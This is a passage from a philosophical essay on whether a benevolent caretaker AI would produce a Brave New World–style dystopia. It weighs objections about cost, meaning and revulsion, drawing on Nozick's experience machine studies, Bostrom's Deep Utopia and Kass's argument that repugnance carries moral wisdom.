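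But the climber was never in danger, and that affects what she achieved. British climbers grade many routes partly by how badly a fall might end, so two routes with equally hard moves can get different grades. Staying calm above a deadly drop is difficult, and the AI has removed most of that difficulty. She can still show strength, skill and patience, but if she trusts the AI, she can't show much courage.

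It might be worse if the AI lifted Nadia only when she asked. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, wrote a series of blog posts on "Fun Theory" in 2008 and 2009, about what would make a very good future worth living in. In one of them, "Harmful Options", he argues that an extra option can make people worse off even if they never take it. Nadia would have to decide at every hard move not to ask for help. Bradford might say that resisting takes effort and so makes the climb a greater achievement, but Nadia didn't go up there to make that kind of effort.

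Bostrom briefly mentions zones where utopia would not apply, and Alexander says that this passage was the only part of the book he liked without reservation. In such a zone, no AI would catch a climber who fell, and she would die. Alexander asks what should happen if she falls into a crevasse, regrets her choice and shouts for help. A safe word would let her call for rescue, but then she would be safe again. He wonders whether the law should allow zones without safe words.

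If the AI can hear her and reach her, it should save her. Her earlier choice deserves respect, but a patient who refused an operation last year can normally change her mind if she is conscious and a surgeon is available. It would be cruel for an AI to listen to her die because she had signed a form, when it could save her. So a caretaker can decently offer real danger only by staying too far away to help. It could keep all machines out of a mountain range and make sure that everyone who went in understood this.

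People would also have much more life to lose from real danger than they do now. If a climb kills one climber in a hundred, someone with forty good years ahead of her loses, on average, about five months of life by attempting it. If medicine had given her a thousand good years, she would lose ten years on average. If she did the climb every year, she would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving the first century. John's complaint that nothing in the World State "costs enough" would hardly apply to such a climb. Many people might decide that the risk was too great and choose a safer pastime.

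Huxley later came to accept something like these zones. The adolescents in *Island* risk a real fall when they climb, but the climb's purpose is artificial, since nobody has any practical need to make it and the adults could easily keep them at home.

### Superior minds nearby

Yudkowsky has a different worry, which a rule about ropes would not address. His post "Amputation of Destiny" discusses the Culture, a rich and kindly society in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels. Its humans have long lives, good parties and almost complete freedom. They live alongside AIs called Minds, which are vastly more intelligent and make nearly all the important decisions. Yudkowsky objects that the Minds have taken the main role, so the humans can no longer shape their own future in any way that matters. He would rather people grew more capable over a long time, at their own pace, than lived from the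 start among beings so far above them.

An obvious reply is that most people already aren't transforming society and are, as Alexander points out, "just sort of getting by". If a hospital nurse resigned tomorrow, the hospital would find another, and her patients would probably do just as well. A nurse who can be happy despite being replaceable ought to be able to live happily near a Mind.

This reply overlooks that the nurse does her share of the work of a group people depend on. The hospital can replace one nurse, but if every nurse stopped work, patients would die. In the Culture, all the humans could stop work at once and society would keep running. Chess players have coped well with stronger machines partly because people still run the world outside the game.

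Yudkowsky's remedy is to build an AI that isn't a person. People would probably envy it less and compare themselves with it less, because it might seem more like the weather than like a brilliant elder brother. No AI person would have to spend its life looking after us, either. But people still wouldn't make the important decisions if this AI made them all. His post "Free to Optimize" is more useful here. He suggests that an AI might do better to improve the background conditions of life than to keep intervening in particular lives, so that what happens to people would still depend mainly on what they did. Such an AI might abolish malaria but leave a town to work out its own quarrels, even if it could have settled them more fairly.

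### A life of games

The philosopher John Danaher thinks we should accept the smaller role. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that paid work is worse for most people than they admit and that we should welcome its end. He then considers two futures. In one, people merge with machines to keep up with them. In the other, which he prefers, people stop competing with machines and spend their lives mainly on games and other pursuits in which nothing very important is at stake. He calls this a "virtual" utopia, but the term also covers activities in the physical world, such as a village chess league.

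Danaher relies on Suits, and his best point is that much of what happens in a game is real. A player who keeps her temper after a bad defeat has really kept it, and her skill and the friends she makes at the club are real too. If the World State had let its golfers care this much about golf, they would have had something John could recognise as worth doing. Instead, Mond's people play to pass the evening, and nobody encourages them to care enough about a game for losing to hurt.

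Suits raised a difficulty for this view at the end of his own book. The grasshopper has a vision in which people in his utopia come to feel that if their lives are only games, they are hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than machine-made ones, and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again. They convince their neighbours, come to see the machines as enemies, and finally outlaw them.

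The vision is a good guess about human psychology. Games are attractive now partly because they are a rest from things that matter more. A surgeon who plays tennis on Saturdays might be less keen on it if she had no operations on Monday. But plenty of people already care more about their football team than about their jobs, and don't lose interest in either. They seem to keep going because other people care too. A goalkeeper in a World Cup final is playing a game, but much of his country will be unhappy if he lets the ball in. Danaher's future therefore depends on Bostrom's fifth answer. A man playing solitaire forever, with an AI adjusting the difficulty, would be in nearly the same position as Peer with his furniture legs.

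### Where Bostrom leaves the question

Bostrom also asks whether lives in a solved world could have meaning. He considers the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. Deeply redundant people can't meet this condition, since the AI would have produced the same things without them. Bostrom replies by asking why it isn't enough that they could still love and appreciate the good things around them, which they would have more opportunity to do than we have.

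Bostrom's own theory allows a life to have meaning even if it produces nothing. He defines a purpose as the meaning of someone's life if it is large enough to take up her life, she has strong reason to embrace it, and this reason comes from outside her everyday existence. A nun who gives her life to the love of God could meet these conditions without producing anything. So could a mathematician who spent centuries admiring theorems that an AI had proved, if admiring them gave her a strong enough reason to embrace that purpose.

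Hammerton finds this effective as exploration but thinks Bostrom stops too soon. Bostrom suggests that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for a shortage of meaning, but he never says how to weigh one against the other, so we can't tell whether the trade would be a good one. He also doesn't defend his theory of meaning against its rivals. *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a less patient complaint that the book leaves its question unanswered, "out of time on page 427". In the book's frame story, a dean cuts off the last lecture.

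The complaint about weighing is fair, and it matters because Mond also says that pleasure and security compensate people for what they have lost. Bostrom offers better pleasures and takes far less away, but without a way to compare gains with losses, he can't show that his trade is good and Mond's is bad. He can better defend it by saying that people in his world would choose it for themselves, though that argument is more about politics than the theory of meaning.

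Some reviewers doubt that purpose will matter so much. The *Book review* on the Bayesian Investor blog suggests that Bostrom is trying to satisfy people close to him, left-wing academics in rich Western countries. Some Eastern traditions discourage attachment to purpose, and anyone who lived for millions of years would probably change their mind about it. Arena Magazine similarly objects that Bostrom writes about humans much like us, when people with the powers he imagines would soon turn themselves into something else.

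They may well be right about what would happen. If people gave up wanting a purpose after centuries of thinking about it, nobody would have grounds to pity them. But a caretaker could produce the same contentment in an afternoon by removing the want, and that would be the case of Ruth and her crosswords again. Even if people might one day stop minding the lack of a purpose, that doesn't justify making them stop now.

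Alexander complains that Bostrom includes several short stories in the book but sets none of them in utopia. He thinks a fair test of whether life in utopia is good is whether one can tell a story about it, and after reading the book he wasn't sure he could write one. The test is rough, because novelists need trouble and a happy fifty-year marriage may not fill a chapter. Readers who use it will tend to side with John, because his idea of a good life comes from tragedies in which most of the main characters die.

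### What nobody should want back

The no-cost objection is right about the World State. Mond relieves people of effort and also prevents them from making any. He gives them the sensations of a fight without an opponent. None of this would be necessary in a solved world. People could still attempt things that took years and often failed. They could face real danger if they went where no machine could reach them and accepted the risk. They could also still matter to their friends and children in ways that no AI would replace, as long as they took some care to prevent it.

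People in a solved world could not be needed in the way that doctors, farmers and engineers are needed now. Some would feel this as a terrible loss, including many of those who do the most good. A surgeon who has spent thirty years saving lives may not be consoled by golf, or by Bradford's claim that golf can be an achievement.

A doctor's work is good mainly because her patients live. Vaccinators spent years travelling from village to village, and by 1980 they had rid the world of smallpox. No one can repeat that achievement, and a doctor who regretted this would have misunderstood why it was worth achieving. A caretaker AI could bring back this kind of purpose by withholding some of its cures. Patients would then suffer so that doctors could feel needed, whereas the young men in John's story at least put up with the flies themselves.

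## Whether the revulsion is evidence

People who dislike the idea of a caretaker AI often say it sounds like *Brave New World* and expect the comparison to settle the matter. Many of them have no particular objection in mind, only a memory of how the novel made them feel. John has the same feeling in Mond's study, where he says that it all seems to him "quite horrible" before he has found any arguments.

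Revulsion can be evidence that something is wrong. Someone who sees a man beating a dog may be sickened before she has thought about why it is wrong, and she is right to be. But the World State has many features that could cause the revulsion, and a caretaker AI would share only some of them. If the revulsion is a response to electric shocks in the nursery, it is not evidence against an AI that would never use them.

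### Taking the World State apart

We can look for the cause of the revulsion with a subtraction test, in which we imagine removing one feature of the World State at a time and ask how much revulsion remains and what it is about.

If the World State abolished its castes by having robots do the factory work and making everyone an Alpha, technicians would no longer starve embryos of oxygen. The crowds of identical twins, which John finds harder to bear than anything else in London, would also disappear. But loudspeakers would still whisper under the children's pillows, and John's mother would still die drugged. Most readers would be less disgusted but still appalled, now mainly because the State decides what its citizens will want.

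The next change is to have parents bring up the children, with ordinary books and discipline. This probably makes the biggest difference. Adults who spend their evenings at the feelies would then go because they enjoy them, much as other people enjoy television. Some readers would think these adults shallow, but it is hard to be horrified by them.

Without soma, people sit through boring lectures sober and feel sad when something sad happens. If the State also opens Mond's safe of banned books and stops restricting physics, anyone tired of the feelies can read *Othello*, and physicists can pursue their research. Without the police and compulsory exile, Helmholtz can stay in London and write whatever he likes.

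This leaves a rich, peaceful and rather frivolous country under ten Controllers whom the public cannot dismiss. Few readers would find it sickening. Yet the unaccountable-rule objection applies almost as strongly as it did at the start, and much of the no-cost objection still applies too, since machines now do all the necessary work. The revulsion was mostly about stunting and conditioning, which a well-designed caretaker AI could avoid. It had very little to do with being ruled by a power that nobody can remove, which would be much harder for a caretaker AI to avoid. So anyone who relied on disgust to judge a caretaker might accept one too easily.

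### How the test can mislead

Some features of the World State have the same effect, so removing one at a time hides what they do. For example, the State bans old books and also trains Deltas to hate books. If it lifted only the ban, the Deltas still wouldn't read. If it stopped only the training, the next generation would want to read but find nothing worth reading. Either change alone would leave people almost as ignorant as before, so a careless tester would conclude that neither the ban nor the training mattered much.

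The test also requires readers to believe what they are told. In a study from around 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues described a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and tell nobody. Many people said this was wrong and kept saying so after they had run out of reasons. Haidt took this to show that the feeling came first and the reasons afterwards. But when Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the study in 2015, they found that most people did not believe the pair would come to no harm. A reader who is told that an AI is benevolent and will stay benevolent may likewise go on imagining one that turns against people. That is a sensible way to think about a real AI, but it means her revulsion is partly about a danger the story was meant to rule out.

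Disgust also spreads to whatever is near its object. In the 1980s the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues dipped a dead cockroach in a glass of juice, and people no longer wanted the juice, although they knew the cockroach had been sterilised. Huxley's twins may taint the World State's benefits for readers in the same way. In chapter 16 of *Brave New World*, John remembers the twins as "human maggots" swarming round his mother's deathbed, and a reader who has just pictured that will struggle to judge free concerts or a world without typhoid on their merits. Pearce complained that Huxley chose details to put his readers off. Huxley admitted that he had made John more eloquent than his upbringing allowed, and that eloquence makes it easier to share John's disgust without examining it.

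### Nozick's experience machine

Researchers have tested a related reaction many times, using a thought experiment by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines that neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain while you float in a tank, giving you any experience you like, such as the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose experiences from a large library two years at a time, coming out briefly to make each new choice. While you are in the tank, you believe that everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so you needn't stay out to look after them. In a 1989 version, you go in for life, and "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy" provide the machines.

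Nozick expected most of us to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and he concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel. We want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought there was no answer to whether someone who had floated in a tank for years was brave or kind. Finally, he objected that the tank limits us to a world that people have made, with no contact with anything deeper.

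Philosophers long treated this as a decisive argument against hedonism, but the fact that most people value contact with reality doesn't prove that it is good for them, just as a widespread love of money doesn't prove that everyone ought to love money. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the argument works best as an inference to the best explanation, namely that so many people care about contact with reality because it is valuable. People make the same kind of inference when they think their horror at the World State shows that something is wrong with it. In both cases, critics can reply that something else explains the reaction better.

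Most of Nozick's reasons for refusing the experience machine don't apply to life in the sectors of Tegmark's dictator, because people there climb real hills and marry real people, and there are facts about whether they are brave or kind. CelestAI's world is closer to the machine, but its residents have real company. Nozick thought that a machine in which everyone shared the same illusion would still be objectionable, though perhaps less so.

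Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which produces in the real world any result that you would have produced, such as curing your patients. Someone who used it could not complain that nothing real had happened, but Nozick found such machines disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us". The result machine fits Bostrom's solved world much better than the tank does. In another of Nozick's examples, we would not want our children to have a very satisfying life that depended on deceptions they would never detect, such as friends who only pretended to admire their work. This example fits the protector god. Nozick wrote that we want to choose "actually (and freely)", and the god's subjects often have only the appearance of such choice.

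### Starting inside the machine

The experiments began with a suspicion that people refuse the machine because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever they already have. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested for this bias by reversing the choice. He asked American undergraduates to imagine that their lives so far had been a computer program and that they could now unplug.

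Each of the three versions had 24 students. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 per cent chose reality when they knew nothing about the life waiting for them there. The figure was 13 per cent when they knew they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent when they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is real, so their refusal to plug in is not evidence that they value reality. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), a later restatement, adds that people may also refuse because they dislike risk.

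The groups were so small that percentages near the middle could easily be off by twenty points, so the difference between 54 and 50 means little. The results are also less damaging to Nozick than they seem. About half the students would have left the only life they had ever known for an unknown one, apparently just because it was real. If status quo bias were the whole explanation, almost none would have left.

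Basil Smith pointed out in 2011 that unplugging might also mean losing everybody you love, which is a rational reason to stay. He tested a version in which people who unplugged had to start life again in reality. His participants were a more varied group than De Brigard's students, and 71 per cent of them chose to stay in the machine, compared with 59 per cent of De Brigard's students in a similar version.

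These results suggest that people who grew up under a caretaker AI would mostly want to keep it, because their friends would live under it too and they would know no other way to live. Their approval would therefore be weak evidence about whether the arrangement was good. The same is true of our reluctance to join them, since we grew up without one.

### Choosing for Boris

A fairer experiment would have no status quo. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, came close to this by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose between the machine and reality for good, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else.

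He handed out his surveys in four first-year classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing, and each student read one scenario. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 (about 84 per cent) preferred reality. Of the roughly 80 who read the scenario about Boris, about 55 per cent said Boris should choose the machine.

The balanced past was only part of what changed their minds. In an earlier run of the experiment, 60 per cent of 124 students chose the machine for a Boris who had already spent half his life in it, compared with 48 per cent of 93 for a Boris who had not. That 12-point difference is less than a third of the gap between Nozick's scenario and the final one. The rest must come from other changes, such as choosing for somebody else and being told that the machine always works. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34 per cent of the students who refused Nozick's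 machine gave reasons that contradicted the story, for example that the machine might break down.

Weijers sees choosing for a stranger as a way to remove bias, since we are often calmer about other people's lives than about our own. But we may also care less about a stranger's independence than about our own, and settle for his comfort. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, reports that some people who refuse the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. The people who design a caretaker AI will be choosing for billions of strangers, and could easily build a world that they would not want to live in themselves. Philosophical training might not protect them, since Löhr found that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across versions of the story.

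### Pills

In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill, and the proportion of people who accepted rose from 29 to 53 per cent.

A pill is more familiar than a tank, which may account for some of the rise. It also leaves people in the real world, where they keep their jobs and families and only their feelings change. The encyclopedia objects that this makes it a different thought experiment, because people are now choosing between pleasure and feelings that suit their situation. The pill is therefore less useful for testing Nozick's argument, but more useful here because soma is also a drug that people take in the real world.

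About half said they would take the pill when it came without Huxley's castes or Linda's death, so the result doesn't suggest that nearly everyone finds drug-induced happiness repellent. But almost as many refused, although the pill would not have cut them off from reality. Perhaps they shared the President's Council's concern that a feeling ought to fit its cause. A caretaker AI that managed everyone's moods but kept them in the real world would therefore meet Nozick's demand for reality, and many people would still object to it.

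### When the happiness is equal

Boris would have been much happier in the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that someone could recommend it to him and still believe that reality matters, as long as they thought so much extra pleasure mattered more. De Brigard's students may have reasoned this way, since far more of them chose reality over the machine when told their real lives were in Monaco than when told they were in prison.

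Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and showed it to 81 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Seventy-three said Boris should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

Participants could not give the hedonist's answer, that it made no difference. According to the encyclopedia, this severely undermines the study. Rowland replies that participants also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said that the two lives were equally good. These explanations are reassuring, though people who have just had to choose often find a reason for their choice.

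Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, raise a more general difficulty they call the freebie problem. People's judgements become unreliable when two options are the same except that one includes an extra good. Offered two identical meals, one with a free mint, most people would take the mint, even if they didn't much like mints. So Rowland's result may show only that reality has a little value.

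The subtraction test is open to the same criticism. Everyone would prefer the World State without the electric shocks if they lost nothing else by it, but this doesn't show how much they would give up to end the shocks. Mond would say that they have to give up something, because "one can't have something for nothing". Applied to a caretaker AI, Rowland's result suggests that most people would rather run their own lives if they would be just as happy doing so. It doesn't show how much sickness or poverty they would accept in order to run their own lives, which is the choice a caretaker would actually present.

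### Friends and family

In the talk *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) reported two new surveys about relationships. He asked 140 Americans on Mechanical Turk about a private machine that would give them the company of enhanced versions of their favourite people, but no real ones. Forty-two per cent said accepting would be best for them. He then gave another 101 people a scenario in which their friends and relatives had all gone into machines of their own and would never be in contact again. Acceptance rose to 68 per cent.

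Much of what people value about reality seems to be the other people in it, so a caretaker that leaves people together would not take away what they most feared losing. A caretaker that supplies the compelling artificial companions Bostrom expects is much harder to defend, because each person who switched to them would give the others less reason to refuse them.

Depressed people in the first survey were also more likely to accept the machine. Weijers warned that this link may be due to chance, because he had looked at many characteristics without correcting for the number of comparisons. A real link would not be surprising, though, since a woman in constant pain has much more to gain from a machine, or a caretaker, than a healthy professor does. Her answer deserves at least as much attention as his.

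The figures also vary widely for nearly the same question. Sixteen per cent of Weijers's students accepted something like Nozick's original offer, as did 29 per cent of Hindriks and Douven's participants and 42 per cent of Weijers's later sample. The samples and the wording differed. Weijers's later machine, for instance, also freed people from illness and disability. Since a few sentences can change the answers this much, we can't infer from any single percentage how much people value reality.

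These experiments vary how real a person's life is, how pleasant it is and who shares it. They don't vary who is in charge of the real world, so they don't test Nozick's complaint about machines that live our lives for us. A more relevant experiment would offer people a choice between two equally happy towns, Norton, run by its elected council, and Sutton, run by its AI. Sutton would then become gradually healthier and richer until people switched. The point at which they switched would measure how much they valued self-government, which a yes-or-no question could not do.

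### More management or less

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed another way to detect status quo bias in "The Reversal Test" (2006). If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad, and that decreasing it would be bad too, she is claiming that the present amount is about the best there could be. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so she should explain why the amount is right. If she can't, her view is probably due to status quo bias.

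Their main example was intelligence. Many people are uneasy about making humans much cleverer, but hardly anyone wants to make them stupider, and there is no obvious reason why the current average should be ideal.

We can try the same test on the amount of AI management in a life. AI systems already choose drivers' routes, block fraudulent payments and decide which videos people see next. Suppose Tom would hate for AI to manage any more of his life than this. We then ask whether he would like it to manage less. He passes the test if he would, and would happily go back to paper maps and more fraud. Otherwise, he has to explain why the current amount, which depends on what companies have sold him so far, is the right one.

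Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be good reasons for keeping things as they are. Evolution may have settled on a useful amount of something, the difficulty of changing may outweigh the benefit, or the change may carry risks that we can't foresee. The evolutionary reason doesn't apply to Tom, because humans didn't evolve with apps. The risk of an irreversible change does, because he could not turn off Tegmark's dictator as he can his satnav. That risk justifies refusing any management that he couldn't later undo, but not an AI that would remind him to take his pills, so some of his reluctance may be bias.

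Tom's answer also shows that the amount of management is not quite the right measure, because it leaves out whether he can stop it. An AI that made half his decisions but would stop when he told it to could be less objectionable than one that made a tenth of them and wouldn't stop. Someone who applied the reversal test only to the amount might conclude that more was better and overlook that difference.

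Bostrom and Ord have a second version, the double reversal test. In their example, a poison in the water supply is going to make everyone less intelligent, so people use a treatment that raises intelligence enough to offset the loss. Years later the poison disappears, and the treatment now leaves people cleverer than they were to begin with. If nobody would then want to reverse the treatment, using it would probably have been good even without the poison.

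Suppose a virus made everyone forgetful, and AI systems took over people's bills, diets and appointments until their lives ran as smoothly as before. When the virus died out, most people would probably keep the help with their bills. By this test, they had a good reason to accept that help before they were ill.

But the argument is weaker for management by an AI than for intelligence. People who have become cleverer are presumably better at judging whether they want to stay that way. After ten years of letting an AI run their affairs, though, people may want to keep it because they have forgotten how to run them themselves. This is De Brigard's result again, and their preference would be even harder to trust if the AI had also influenced what they wanted.

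### The wisdom of repugnance

Leon Kass, who used Huxley's novel as a warning against biotechnology, also wrote the best-known defence of trusting disgust. In "The Wisdom of Repugnance", published in *The New Republic* in 1997, a few months after scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, he called for a ban on cloning people. He admitted that repugnance is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But he thought that in crucial cases it expresses a wisdom we can't fully put into words. He asked whether anyone could adequately justify our horror at father-daughter incest, even with consent, or at eating human flesh, and whether failing to do so would make that horror suspect.

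He is right that we don't need to wait for a theory. Every moral argument has to stop somewhere, usually at a judgement that simply seems true. Nozick's argument stops at our reluctance to enter the tank. Someone who rejected all such reactions could not show whether Mond was right or wrong, since the belief that happiness is good also rests on how it seems to us.

Nussbaum made the case against disgust in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004). She argued that disgust is mainly about contamination and our discomfort at being animals that ooze and decay. Throughout history, people have used it to keep down Jews, women, gay men and members of low castes by describing them as slimy or dirty. She thought anger was a better guide for the law because an angry person, unlike a disgusted one, claims that somebody has done harm, and other people can check whether that is true.

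John's disgust at the twins supports her. He calls them maggots, although they are the people the State has wronged most. The Hatchery stunted them, and they did nothing to him until he threw away their soma. If he had been angry on their behalf, he would have had the right target, the State. He does try to free them, but the revulsion many readers take from these scenes is at least partly revulsion at the victims.

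Repugnance can fade, as one of Kass's own early objections shows. In the early 1970s he objected to in-vitro fertilisation, before any baby had been born that way. More than ten million people have been since, and hardly anybody shudders at them. Huxley's first readers may have found the Hatchery's test tubes almost as horrible as the technicians' use of alcohol and lack of oxygen to stunt the embryos. Most readers now would pass over the test tubes but be just as horrified by the stunting.

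Kass could answer that people have grown callous about test-tube babies. Perhaps they have, but he needs some way to tell whether they lost wisdom or a prejudice, and he can't use the revulsion to decide, because it was equally strong in both cases. We have to look at what happened to the children, and then we are relying on reasons that someone without the revulsion could accept.

The more often people feel revulsion at harmless things, the weaker it is as evidence of harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you think a strange new society is equally likely to be bad or fine. You would recoil from 95 per cent of the bad ones, but also from 80 per cent of the fine ones, because they are strange. Recoiling from this one should then raise your estimate of the chance that it is bad from 50 per cent to only about 54 per cent. If you recoiled from just 10 per cent of the fine ones, your estimate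 should rise to about 90 per cent.

People are probably closer to the better figure when they react to electric shocks to babies, which have obvious victims and which almost nobody would get used to. They are probably closer to the worse one when they react to unfamiliar technology. A caretaker AI would be very unfamiliar, so immediate horror at the idea is weak evidence against it, but still a good reason to look for what caused the feeling. If someone finds that the AI has been adjusting people's wants to make them easier to please, she has a real objection that she could put to somebody who felt no horror.

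### Happiness that looks squalid

Even a good society might look unattractive from outside. Mond tells John that contentment looks squalid beside grand passions and heroic struggles, which he calls "the over-compensations for misery". Bostrom has similarly remarked that most utopias seem cloying.

They are both right about how utopias look. Imagine a couple in their sixties who spend Sunday making soup, arguing mildly about a crossword and waiting for their grandchildren to arrive. Many people would like to have such a Sunday, though few would pay to watch it at the theatre. *Othello* is much better to watch, but nobody would want to live through its events. A reader sees a utopia as an audience sees a play, so her finding it boring or too sweet is a poor reason to think that she would dislike living there.

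But this excuses only happiness that looks dull, and John sees the difference. He grants that happiness may never be grand, then asks whether it need be "quite so bad as those twins". Mond replies, "But how useful!" and explains how the twins keep the State stable. That may be a reason for having twins, but it doesn't answer John's question of whether happiness requires them.
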